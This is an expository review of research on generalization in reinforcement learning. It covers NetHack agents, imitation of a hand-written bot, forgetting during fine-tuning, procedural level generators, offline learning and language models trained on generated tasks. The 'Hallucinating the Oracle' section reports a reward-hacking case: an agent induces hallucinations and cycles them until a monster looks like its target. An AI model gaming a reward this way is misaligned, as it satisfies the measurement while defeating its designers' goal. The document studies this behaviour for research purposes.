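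The researchers trained agents on different numbers of seeds and tested them on 100 held-out seeds. One task rewarded increases in the game's score, and the other rewarded finding the stairs to the next floor within 1,000 steps. Agents trained on few seeds did well on those seeds but poorly on new ones. Test performance rose steadily with the number of training seeds, and at about 1,000 seeds it was close to training performance.

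Procgen shows the same pattern, but usually with larger numbers of levels. With 1,000 levels, IMPALA-CNN still had a gap of 13 percentage points in CoinRun, and some Procgen games needed 10,000 levels. This doesn't mean that generalizing is easier in NetHack. Its symbols leave no background artwork for an agent to rely on, and a NetHack seed supplies more variety than a CoinRun seed. NetHack builds each floor when the player first arrives, using the same stream of random numbers that decides fights, so two games with the same seed can have different second floors.

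The agents also learned only the opening of the game. After a billion steps on constantly changing seeds, the baseline playing a monk reached floor 5.4 on average in a dungeon of more than 50 floors. A narrow gap at that level of play is not evidence of how the agents would perform on the other floors. Scores also varied widely by character, with the monk averaging 748 points and the tourist 11.

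### Building small tasks from the same game

Küttler and colleagues describe one of the later obstacles, an island. The surrounding water can rust the character's armour, and a kraken may drag the character under. Greasing the armour prevents both, but a cursed can of grease makes the character drop their weapon. An agent that dies on the fifth floor never reaches the island, so it gets no practice at handling these dangers.

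With *MiniHack*, a researcher can start the agent beside a pool, on a map that contains only the pool, a kraken and a can of grease. The ordinary rules of NetHack apply, and the objects are placed at random. The researcher can hold back some arrangements for testing, then add a cursed can as a separate condition. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) describes the purpose of MiniHack as testing particular capabilities. But a task like this removes what makes the full game distinctive, because the agent doesn't have to find the grease 10,000 turns earlier, decide to keep it and avoid starving in the meantime.

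### Hand-written bots and learned agents

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that compared learned agents with hand-written programs on the full game. It attracted 631 submissions. The organizers rotated the characters and ran 4,096 games for each final submission. They ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score.

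No entry won a game, and the top three were all hand-written bots. The best, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300. The best entry in the neural category scored about a third of that, and it used a neural network only for fighting, with hand-written rules for everything else. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* reports a larger gap between bots and neural entries, more than fourfold, probably because it compares different entries.

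AutoAscend consists of strategies that can interrupt one another. It explores until a monster appears, then fights, and stops fighting if it needs emergency healing. It remembers floors it has left. It eats safe, fresh corpses until it is full, eats food from its pack if it still gets hungry, and prays when it is about to faint, but at most once every 500 turns. A learned agent has to discover all this from changes in the score, while choosing single key presses, and even throwing a dagger takes three. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark for language models in games, gives similar reasons why agents trained from scratch fail: rare rewards, very long games and a large role for chance.

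### Copying the bot

Since AutoAscend can play any number of games, a network can also learn by imitating it. In behavioural cloning, the network receives the history h of a game and learns to give a high probability to the action a that the bot chose next, by minimizing

L = −𝔼[ln π(a | h)].

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) studied how much imitation learning improves with more data and larger networks. They trained networks of ten sizes, from 200,000 to 200 million parameters, and found which size earned the highest score for each amount of computation C. The best size grew roughly as C^0.51 and the best number of training examples as C^0.49. With ten times the computation, the best network is therefore about three times as large and trains on about three times as many examples.

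They used this trend to choose a network with 45 million parameters to train on 55 billion examples. Playing a human monk, the network scored 7,784, slightly more than predicted. That beat the 4,504 scored by the best earlier agent trained only on recorded games, but was far below the bot's average of 17,274. The researchers' cloned agents matched the expert they copied in seven of eight Atari games, but in NetHack the fitted curve levels off well below the bot's score.

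One likely reason is that the network lacks some of the information the bot has. The loss kept falling considerably as the researchers lengthened the visible history to 4,096 steps, and it fell further when they included the inventory, which earlier work had often left out. They measured only the loss, not the score, for these changes, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap the changes would close.

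### Forgetting skills before they are needed

A cloned network might improve further by playing the game itself. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an earlier network from Tuyls and colleagues, which had learned from 115 billion of AutoAscend's moves and scored just over 5,000. Ordinary fine-tuning with a version of PPO made the network worse, and it didn't recover.

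The cloned network rarely left the first floor, so nearly all its new experience initially came from there. Each update changed weights that also controlled its behaviour on deeper floors, and the agent visited those floors too rarely to correct the damage.

Wołczyk and colleagues show the mechanism in a much simpler task. An agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It sees −c on the way out and +c on the way back, and it moves right with probability σ(w·o + b), where o is what it sees and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The agent has already learned the way back. If c is small, it has learned this mainly by making b negative, which favors going left whatever it sees. Learning the way out pushes b up, so the agent forgets the way back before it has reached the apple even once. If c is large, the agent relies on w instead and forgets much less.

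The remedy is to penalize the network for departing from its original policy π₀. The penalty is

𝔼[KL(π₀(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))],

where KL measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. The researchers averaged it either over situations s that the agent itself reached, a method called kickstarting, or over situations from the bot's recorded games. Both methods beat the original network, and kickstarting did best, with a score of more than 10,000.

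To test separate skills, the researchers saved 200 games when AutoAscend first reached the fourth floor and another 200 when it reached its first Sokoban puzzle, a box-pushing floor like the game in the earlier planning studies. Each agent then took over from these saved games. Both penalties preserved skill on the fourth floor. The penalty that used the bot's games worked better on Sokoban, because those games included the puzzle from the start of fine-tuning, while the kickstarted agent didn't reach it until much later. Solving the puzzle brings no immediate points, but it unlocks equipment that matters later in the game.

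The same kind of forgetting occurred in *Montezuma's Revenge* and in a simulated robot task, but there the researchers had deliberately pretrained the agents only on the later stages. In NetHack, a slightly imperfect copy of the bot was enough to cause it. The experiment covers only one kind of character, but it shows why counting training seeds can mislead in a long game, since an agent can play in a million different dungeons and get almost no practice on the fourth floor.

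| Agent, playing a human monk | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, 2020 | 748 |
| Best earlier agent trained only on recorded games | 4,504 |
| Cloned from 55 billion examples | 7,784 |
| Cloned, then fine-tuned with kickstarting | 10,588 |
| AutoAscend | 17,274 |

The 2020 agent had fewer actions available, so its score is only roughly comparable. No later study discussed here reports a higher score for a learned agent playing this character.

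### What the score leaves out

These scores are a poor measure of how close an agent is to winning. The 2020 agent reached the fifth floor on average and scored 748. The cloned network that Wołczyk and colleagues started from scored more than 5,000 but rarely left the first floor. Early in the game, points come mainly from killing monsters and going deeper, so an agent can earn many by surviving near the entrance.

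According to Hambro and colleagues, a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest possible score. AutoAscend averages more than that as a monk, although it came nowhere near winning the game. Humans average 6.98 million points in games they win, so a rise from 5,000 to 10,000 is a tiny part of the distance.

The competition's ranking by median score also affected how the entries played. Some kept weak characters on the top floors to protect them, but these characters often starved because food runs out if a character doesn't explore. Others ended a game once they had enough points.

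The score still has some use as a measure of play. Hambro and colleagues note that higher scores generally go along with better play, and in the imitation study the score rose smoothly as the networks copied the bot more accurately. It is less satisfactory as a training signal. Onuki, Tahara and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Models Deep Reinforcement Learning for NetHack Strategies* that it rewards the agent too rarely for the agent to learn the value of its actions.

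### Language models in 2026

Language models start with some knowledge of NetHack, but how well they play depends heavily on how they choose actions. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) tested models without training them on the game. GPT-5 played 32 games with each way of choosing actions.

| GPT-5's actions | Average score | Average depth | Games reaching floor 6 | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
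| Ready-made skills | 1,279 | 5.7 | 54% | $6.44 |
| Basic actions only | 233 | 1.5 | 0% | $50.41 |

With the skills, GPT-5 got almost four times as deep for about an eighth of the cost. It also reached the Oracle, a character who lives between the fifth and ninth floors, in about two of the 32 games. Like AutoAscend's strategies, the skills carry out long sequences of key presses, so whoever wrote them deserves part of the credit for the result.

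GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models. *PRO-LONG* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, as coding agents that could consult a log of their play, and reports that the log significantly improved their NetHack results. These results are hard to compare with those of the learned monks because the models played under different conditions. Language models may also have been trained on players' guides to NetHack, so good play on a new seed doesn't show what they learned from experience in other dungeons.

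### A full moon

In 2024, a network that Tuyls had trained suddenly began scoring about 40% lower than usual at NetHack. Bartłomiej Cupiał, who was working with it alongside Wołczyk, spent hours looking for a bug before asking Tuyls, who replied, "Oh yes, it's probably a full moon today." Cupiał told the story in a thread on X, quoted in the Ars Technica article *What kind of bug would make machine learning suddenly 40% worse at NetHack?* (2024).

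NetHack reads the date from the computer's clock. On a full moon, it shows a message saying the player is lucky, adds a point to the character's luck and mostly keeps werecreatures in their animal forms. If anything, this makes the game easier. The network probably did worse on full moons because few or none of the games it was trained to imitate were played on such days. The message alone might have been enough to worsen its play, since the network receives the game's messages as input and its recurrent layer can carry their effect forward. A researcher could test this by showing the message on an ordinary night and, separately, hiding it on a full moon.

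A NetHack seed fixes only part of an episode's context, which can be written as c = (seed, u), where u stands for everything else that affects the game, such as the date, the character and the software's settings. A test on held-out seeds measures generalization to new dungeons only if u has the same distribution in training and testing. An unnoticed change in that distribution makes the test out-of-distribution. Replaying some training seeds on the day of the test would reveal the problem, because the score would drop on those as well.

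Küttler and colleagues dealt with one such variable by switching off "bones files", which let a character come across the remains and ghosts of characters from earlier games. They also ask researchers to report the character, game options, allowed actions and number of training seeds, though their list omits the date.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

The full-moon greeting also turns up in an experiment on rewards. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, had the language model Llama 2 compare 500,000 pairs of game messages and choose the one that suggested better progress. They then trained a reward model r so that the probability of preferring message a to message b was

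P(a ≻ b) = eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾).

An agent playing NetHack received this reward for messages in the top half of the ranking, and the reward for each message was divided by the cube of the number of times it had already appeared in that game. When the researchers told Llama 2 to favour going down the dungeon, the full-moon greeting was among the messages that rose most in the ranking, though it is unrelated to going down.

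With the standard instructions, agents trained only on the language model's preferences earned a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. The agents trained on the score rushed downstairs and died. They also killed their pet in 99.4% of games, because that earns points, while the agents trained on the language model's preferences killed it in about a third of games.

The researchers then added a reward for finding the Oracle. No earlier agent had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations, but theirs succeeded about 30% of the time. It almost always stayed on the first floor, where it waited for a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. While a character hallucinates, monsters change their appearance at random. The agent stood next to a monster until it looked like the Oracle, and the program counted the task as complete.

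A reader of D'Oro's post about the finding, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, objected that this should hardly ever work, because with about 385 kinds of monster, the agent would need about 137 turns beside a dangerous creature for a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle. One of the paper's lead authors found that pressing Enter changes the hallucination without using up a turn, so the agent could press it repeatedly while the monster stood still.

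### A faulty reward or the wrong goal?

The training reward here was faulty, whereas in goal misgeneralization it is correct. It checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent's, so the agent received reward for hallucinated Oracles throughout training. The agent did what its reward encouraged, and nothing changed between training and testing.

A second experiment supports this. The researchers ruled out the trick by correcting the reward so that finding the Oracle counted only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Agents trained on this corrected task still found the Oracle, though less often.

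The faulty reward only partly explains the agent's behaviour. When the researchers reworded their instructions to Llama 2 without changing the meaning much, the agent learned to go down and find the real Oracle, even though the trick would still have earned the reward. This resembles the colour and shape experiments, where agents with equally useful cues came to rely on different ones.

Klissarov and colleagues call the phenomenon "misalignment by composition", because neither reward led to the trick by itself. But the Oracle reward was already faulty, and combining the two rewards mostly exposed that fault. An agent trained on the Oracle reward alone was too weak to survive long enough to find a yellow mold. Adding the language model's preferences gave agents the skills to get that far.

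NetHack makes the two kinds of failure hard to separate. To demonstrate goal misgeneralization, an experimenter must know that the reward was right in training. That is easy to check in CoinRun, but NetHack has hundreds of interacting monsters and objects, so nobody can list every way of putting the Oracle's symbol on the screen. The experimenter must also show that the agent could have achieved the intended goal. An agent that rushes downstairs and dies may have the wrong goal or may be bad at fighting.

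For a cleaner test, researchers could use MiniHack to train agents in small dungeons with the corrected reward and the Oracle always in the middle of the map, then move the Oracle. An agent that still went to the middle would have learned a proxy goal, as the mice did when trained with the cheese always in the corner.

### Why few researchers look inside NetHack agents

None of the NetHack studies described here probes an agent's representation of the game or edits that representation to change the agent's behaviour. Wołczyk and colleagues examined how fine-tuning alters a network's internal activity, but in the robot task.

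NetHack's symbols already identify each object, so an agent's interesting features would be more abstract than a coin detector, such as a memory of where the stairs were on an earlier floor. Such features may be spread over a recurrent layer and thousands of time steps.

Controlled comparisons are also harder to set up in NetHack. Researchers could run a maze network on the same maze with and without cheese, but in NetHack a single different action can change every later dice roll and floor. An edit meant to redirect an agent also requires an agent that reliably pursues something, but most learned NetHack agents die within the first few floors.

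The obstacles are practical, and NetHack's software helps by supplying exact labels for the map, the inventory and the character's condition. The forgetting experiment would be a good place to start. Researchers could train a probe for the position of Sokoban's boxes before fine-tuning and apply it again afterwards. This could help show whether the network still represents the puzzle but no longer acts on it, or has lost the representation as well.

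## Do the findings hold for other generators, recorded data and language models?

Most experiments so far let an agent play levels from one hand-written generator and then test it on new levels from the same generator. Training on more levels usually improved results on the new ones. Other researchers have changed the generator, replaced live play with recordings, or trained language models instead of game agents. More variety generally helped in these studies too, but nearly all the tests used cases similar to those added in training.

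### What a generator leaves out

For *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues wrote level generators for four arcade-style games. At high difficulty, a generator could produce about 10²⁴ levels. They trained agents on a new level in every episode, then tested them on 30 generated levels and five designed by people. The table gives the average score as a percentage of the maximum, for whichever training method did best on the hardest generated levels.

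| Game | Hardest generated levels | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63 | 62 |
| Zelda | 66 | 29 |
| Boulderdash | 28 | 14 |
| Frogs | 57 | 0 |

Scores carried over fully only in Solarfox, and that result comes from a single training run. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, the agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the five human-designed ones. One of the five has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four look similar to some generated levels, and the researchers couldn't explain why the agents failed there.

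In a more direct comparison from the Zelda results, an agent trained on only four human-designed levels scored 1.91 on the fifth, while agents trained for as long on generated levels scored at most 0.96. On the hardest generated levels, the first agent scored 2.37 and the others up to 4.28. For the human-designed test level, four levels of the same kind were evidently better training than an unlimited supply of generated ones. But this is only one test level, and both scores on it are far below the maximum of 8.

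A short calculation shows why more levels may not help. Suppose an agent with policy π trains on n levels from generator G and is tested on levels from generator H. The drop in its return has two parts:

(1/n) · Σᵢ R(π, cᵢ) − 𝔼_H[R] = {(1/n) · Σᵢ R(π, cᵢ) − 𝔼_G[R]} + {𝔼_G[R] − 𝔼_H[R]}.

The first part is the ordinary generalization gap, which usually shrinks as n grows. The second part is the difference between the two generators. If G never puts a river in the starting row, training on more levels from G gives the agent no practice with that layout, just as adding CoinRun seeds doesn't move the coin. More levels from G can still help indirectly, by teaching skills that also work in H.

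### Four kinds of map for a robot

*Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) measured how well skills transfer between four map generators. The researchers used PPO to train a simulated robot with a laser scanner to reach a goal without hitting anything. The first generator scatters obstacles in open space, the second builds mazes, the third builds corridors that meet at irregular angles, and the fourth fits tiles together to make warehouses, caves, labyrinths and obstacle courses. The researchers trained one policy on each generator and a fifth on all four, for 100 million steps each. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 new maps on which each policy reached the goal, averaged over three training runs.

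| Trained on | Open space | Mazes | Irregular corridors | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| Irregular corridors | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

The policy trained in open space crashed in almost every maze because it drove straight at the goal. The policy trained in mazes did much better in open space, though it sometimes overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out.

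Each of the four specialists was tested on the three generators it hadn't trained on, and their averages were 34%, 64%, 75% and 84%, in the order of the table. The tile generator produces the most varied maps, and the policy trained on it transferred best. This suggests that the range of map properties matters as well as the number of maps, but there are only four generators and they also differ in difficulty.

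The policy trained on all four kinds of map averaged 91.5%. It matched or nearly matched every specialist, even though only a quarter of its episodes used each kind. Jestel and colleagues conclude that generator diversity is the most important factor for generalization. Their evidence is incomplete, because all the simulated tests of this policy used generators it had trained on. Training on three generators and testing on the fourth would be a better test.

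They also tried the policy on a real robot. It crossed a cluttered room with unfamiliar obstacles, including traffic cones and footballs, but in a physical maze it drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal.

Some of the failures in mazes came mainly from a lack of information about where to go, rather than from too little variety in training. In a second experiment on all four kinds of map, a policy without memory solved 70.3% of the mazes. With the same generators, adding a recurrent layer raised this to 81.0%, and giving the policy directions from a path planner raised it to 98.8%.

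### Learning from recorded play

An agent that plays for itself influences what it sees, so adding levels also changes the situations it gets into. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed recording of someone else's play. It can imitate the recorded actions, as the cloned NetHack networks did, or apply offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the recorded rewards to estimate which actions were better. Most offline methods also discourage actions that aren't in the recording, because the agent can't test them.

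In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with six offline methods on all sixteen Procgen games. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels for 25 million steps, recorded a million steps of each finished agent's play on those levels, and trained the offline methods on the recordings. Every offline method did worse than PPO on both training and held-out levels. Plain imitation was the best offline method on both, even when half of the recording came from an earlier version of the PPO agent that scored 50% as much.

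The last result is surprising, because offline reinforcement learning is supposed to do better than imitation when some of the recorded play is poor. When the researchers trained and tested on one level, offline learning matched or beat imitation in most games. They suspect that its caution hurts it on new levels, where much of what the agent sees is missing from the recording. They think PPO did better because an agent meets a wider range of situations when it collects its own experience. PPO also had 25 times as much experience.

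The researchers then compared more levels with more data:

- They kept the recording at a million steps but spread it over 200 to 100,000 levels. Training scores hardly changed, while scores on held-out levels rose significantly.
- They kept the 200 levels but increased the recording from one million to ten million steps. Both scores rose slightly, and the gap stayed about the same.

This agrees with the results for agents that play for themselves, but the first comparison changed both the number of levels and the agent being imitated, because Mediratta and colleagues trained a new PPO agent to make the recording for each set of levels. Recording the same PPO agent on every set would separate the effect of the number of levels from the effect of the agent. Also, if an episode lasts 100 steps, a million steps contain 10,000 episodes, so at most 10,000 of the 100,000 levels in the largest set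 can appear in the recording.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) partly reproduced the ranking. On seven Procgen games, with recordings of good, mediocre and random play, plain imitation was the best of the older methods in five. The paper's new method trains a world model on the recordings, then trains the agent inside it. Each imagined episode starts from a recorded screen, and the method more often picks screens from which the agent did better than its critic predicted. It beat all the older methods in every game, by 17% to 48%.

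Some of these scores look less impressive next to random play. The table compares held-out returns in three of the games with the random-play returns that Keshari measured on the easy setting.

| Game | Random play | Imitation | Best offline reinforcement learning | Practice in a world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.31 | 5.12 | 6.20 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 4.68 | 0.50 | 5.61 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.10 | 0.44 | 2.91 |

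The two studies may have used different settings, but if they are comparable, no method in the table beat chance in Heist, where the reported improvement over the best older method was 38%. The rule for choosing actions may also explain part of imitation's lead in Miner. Methods that estimate the value of each action usually play greedily, and greedy play was enough to push Keshari's Miner agents below chance.

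More varied recordings don't always help. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that adding recordings made for other tasks lowered the performance of every offline reinforcement learning method it tested. On a simulated humanoid robot, performance fell by more than half. The added recordings came from agents with different goals, whereas the extra Procgen levels all had the same goal.

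### Language models and generated tasks

Researchers now use procedural generation to train language models to reason. The generator produces a problem, such as a list to sort or a Sudoku to solve, and a program checks the answer and assigns the reward. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 such generators with adjustable difficulty. Each generator can produce practically unlimited problems, so the question is whether a model benefits from training on more kinds of task.

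Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, tested this with 400 hand-written generators. They held out 50 generators and used 50 problems from each as the test. They trained each of four language models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the remaining generators, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. Training on more generators raised all four models' accuracy on the held-out tasks.

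The rest of the training was identical, so a model trained on 256 generators saw far fewer problems of each kind. Its advantage therefore came from the variety of tasks, not the number of problems. The design matches the Procgen experiment, except that it varies the number of generators instead of the number of levels.

However, some held-out tasks may closely resemble training tasks. For example, the collection includes both the logic puzzle Binario and a version without its adjacency rule. If a held-out generator has one close relative among the other 399, the chance that the relative is in the training set is 4% with 16 training generators and 64% with 256. Some of the improvement could therefore come from near-duplicates, and holding out whole families of tasks would show how much. The researchers also used only one series of nested sets, so the result for a single generator depends on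 which one they picked.

The problems had to be suitably difficult as well as varied. In the main experiments, a generator produced harder problems once the model solved 90% of those at the generator's current highest level. After 400 training steps on 256 generators, these highest levels ranged from 0 to 12. Training on a fixed range of 0 to 20 for every task gave worse results, even though that range included every level the models had reached.

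Zeng and colleagues also tested on six existing benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic, all unrelated to their generators. They started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that was no longer improving much with reinforcement learning. Training it on all 400 generators for about 1,100 hours of GPU time raised its average score by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing its original training for 3,600 hours raised the score by 0.49 points. What the model learned from the new tasks clearly transferred to the benchmarks, but this comparison doesn't show how the benefit depends on the number of generators.

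### What pretraining changes

A CoinRun agent starts with random weights, so the experimenter knows every level it has played. A language model, however, may have already learned from its training text how to solve a newly generated problem, just as it may have learned about NetHack from players' guides. Many of Zeng and colleagues' generators are based on programming competition problems, and solutions to such problems are widely available online. ProRL-1.5B-v2 had already trained on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. A held-out task is therefore new only relative to the latest stage of training.

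The comparison between 1 and 256 generators is still fair, because each model started from the same weights in every condition. But it can't show whether a model learned new methods or became better at using ones it already knew. The four models also aren't fully independent replications, since ProRL-1.5B-v2 is a further-trained version of another model in the experiment.

Pretraining also teaches language models what words mean before they play a game. In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) took text games whose descriptions matched their rules, so that poison, for example, lowered the player's health. When they reversed the descriptions but kept the rules the same, the language models' performance fell by 68.8%. An agent that starts with random weights has not learned anything about poison, so swapping the labels before training would not affect it.

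### Games written by language models

Language models also wrote the games in that experiment. Given a theme, AutoEnv's models write the rules, a level generator and a program that estimates the highest possible reward, at an average cost of $4.12 per game. *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write arcade games in JavaScript, including imitations of all sixteen Procgen games. An agent can train on about a million steps of these games per second on one machine with four GPUs.

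These systems address the main limit of hand-written generators, which vary only what their programmers chose to vary. With PlayTrain, a researcher can usually get a new variant by making a single request in plain English instead of editing source code. For instance, Truong and colleagues produced a version of Q*bert with a much larger map, and moved the arctic game Frostbite to a jungle without changing its rules.

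But one request can change several things at once. A variant of Breakout with three balls also has smaller bricks, and a lost ball never comes back. If an agent fails at it, we can't tell which change caused the failure. The imitations also differ from the originals in their details, so a score on an imitation of CoinRun shouldn't be compared with published CoinRun scores.

AutoEnv provides a clearer example of an unintended change. Eight of its 36 published games were written with misleading descriptions from the start. Language models averaged 41% of the estimated maximum reward in these games and 35% in the others, even though the experiment with reversed descriptions showed that misleading descriptions make a game harder. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these eight games probably had simpler rules, although nobody had asked for that.

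Automatic checks catch only some faults. PlayTrain's check runs each game and confirms that repeating the same actions produces the same images, so a game with an unreachable coin could pass. People can find such faults by playing, and 20 participants played eight of the games, but checking hundreds of variants by hand would remove much of the advantage of generating them. Zeng and colleagues tried having language models write their task generators, but this led to ambiguous questions, invalid problems and unreliable answer checkers, so they wrote all 400 generators themselves.

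AutoEnv's checks are stricter, but they bias comparisons between models. AutoEnv tests whether the goal can be reached and discards any game in which a weaker language model consistently scores higher than a stronger one. Of 100 themes, 65 led to games that passed, and the researchers then left out games that were too easy or too hard. The seven models they tested on the final 36 games scored between 12% and 49%. This spread is partly a result of discarding games in which the weaker model did better.

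Zhang and colleagues also report that a fixed learning method helps less as the number of games grows. Their methods use a language model to rewrite an agent's instructions or code after it has played. The best method added 7 to 8 points on six games but only 3 points on all 36. However, the agents in the two experiments used different language models, and one of the graphs adds games in order from most helped to least, so the average gain has to fall. More importantly, the agents learned each game separately, so the result does not contradict the other findings on variety. To find out whether variety helps, researchers would have to train one agent on many written games and test it on games it had never played.
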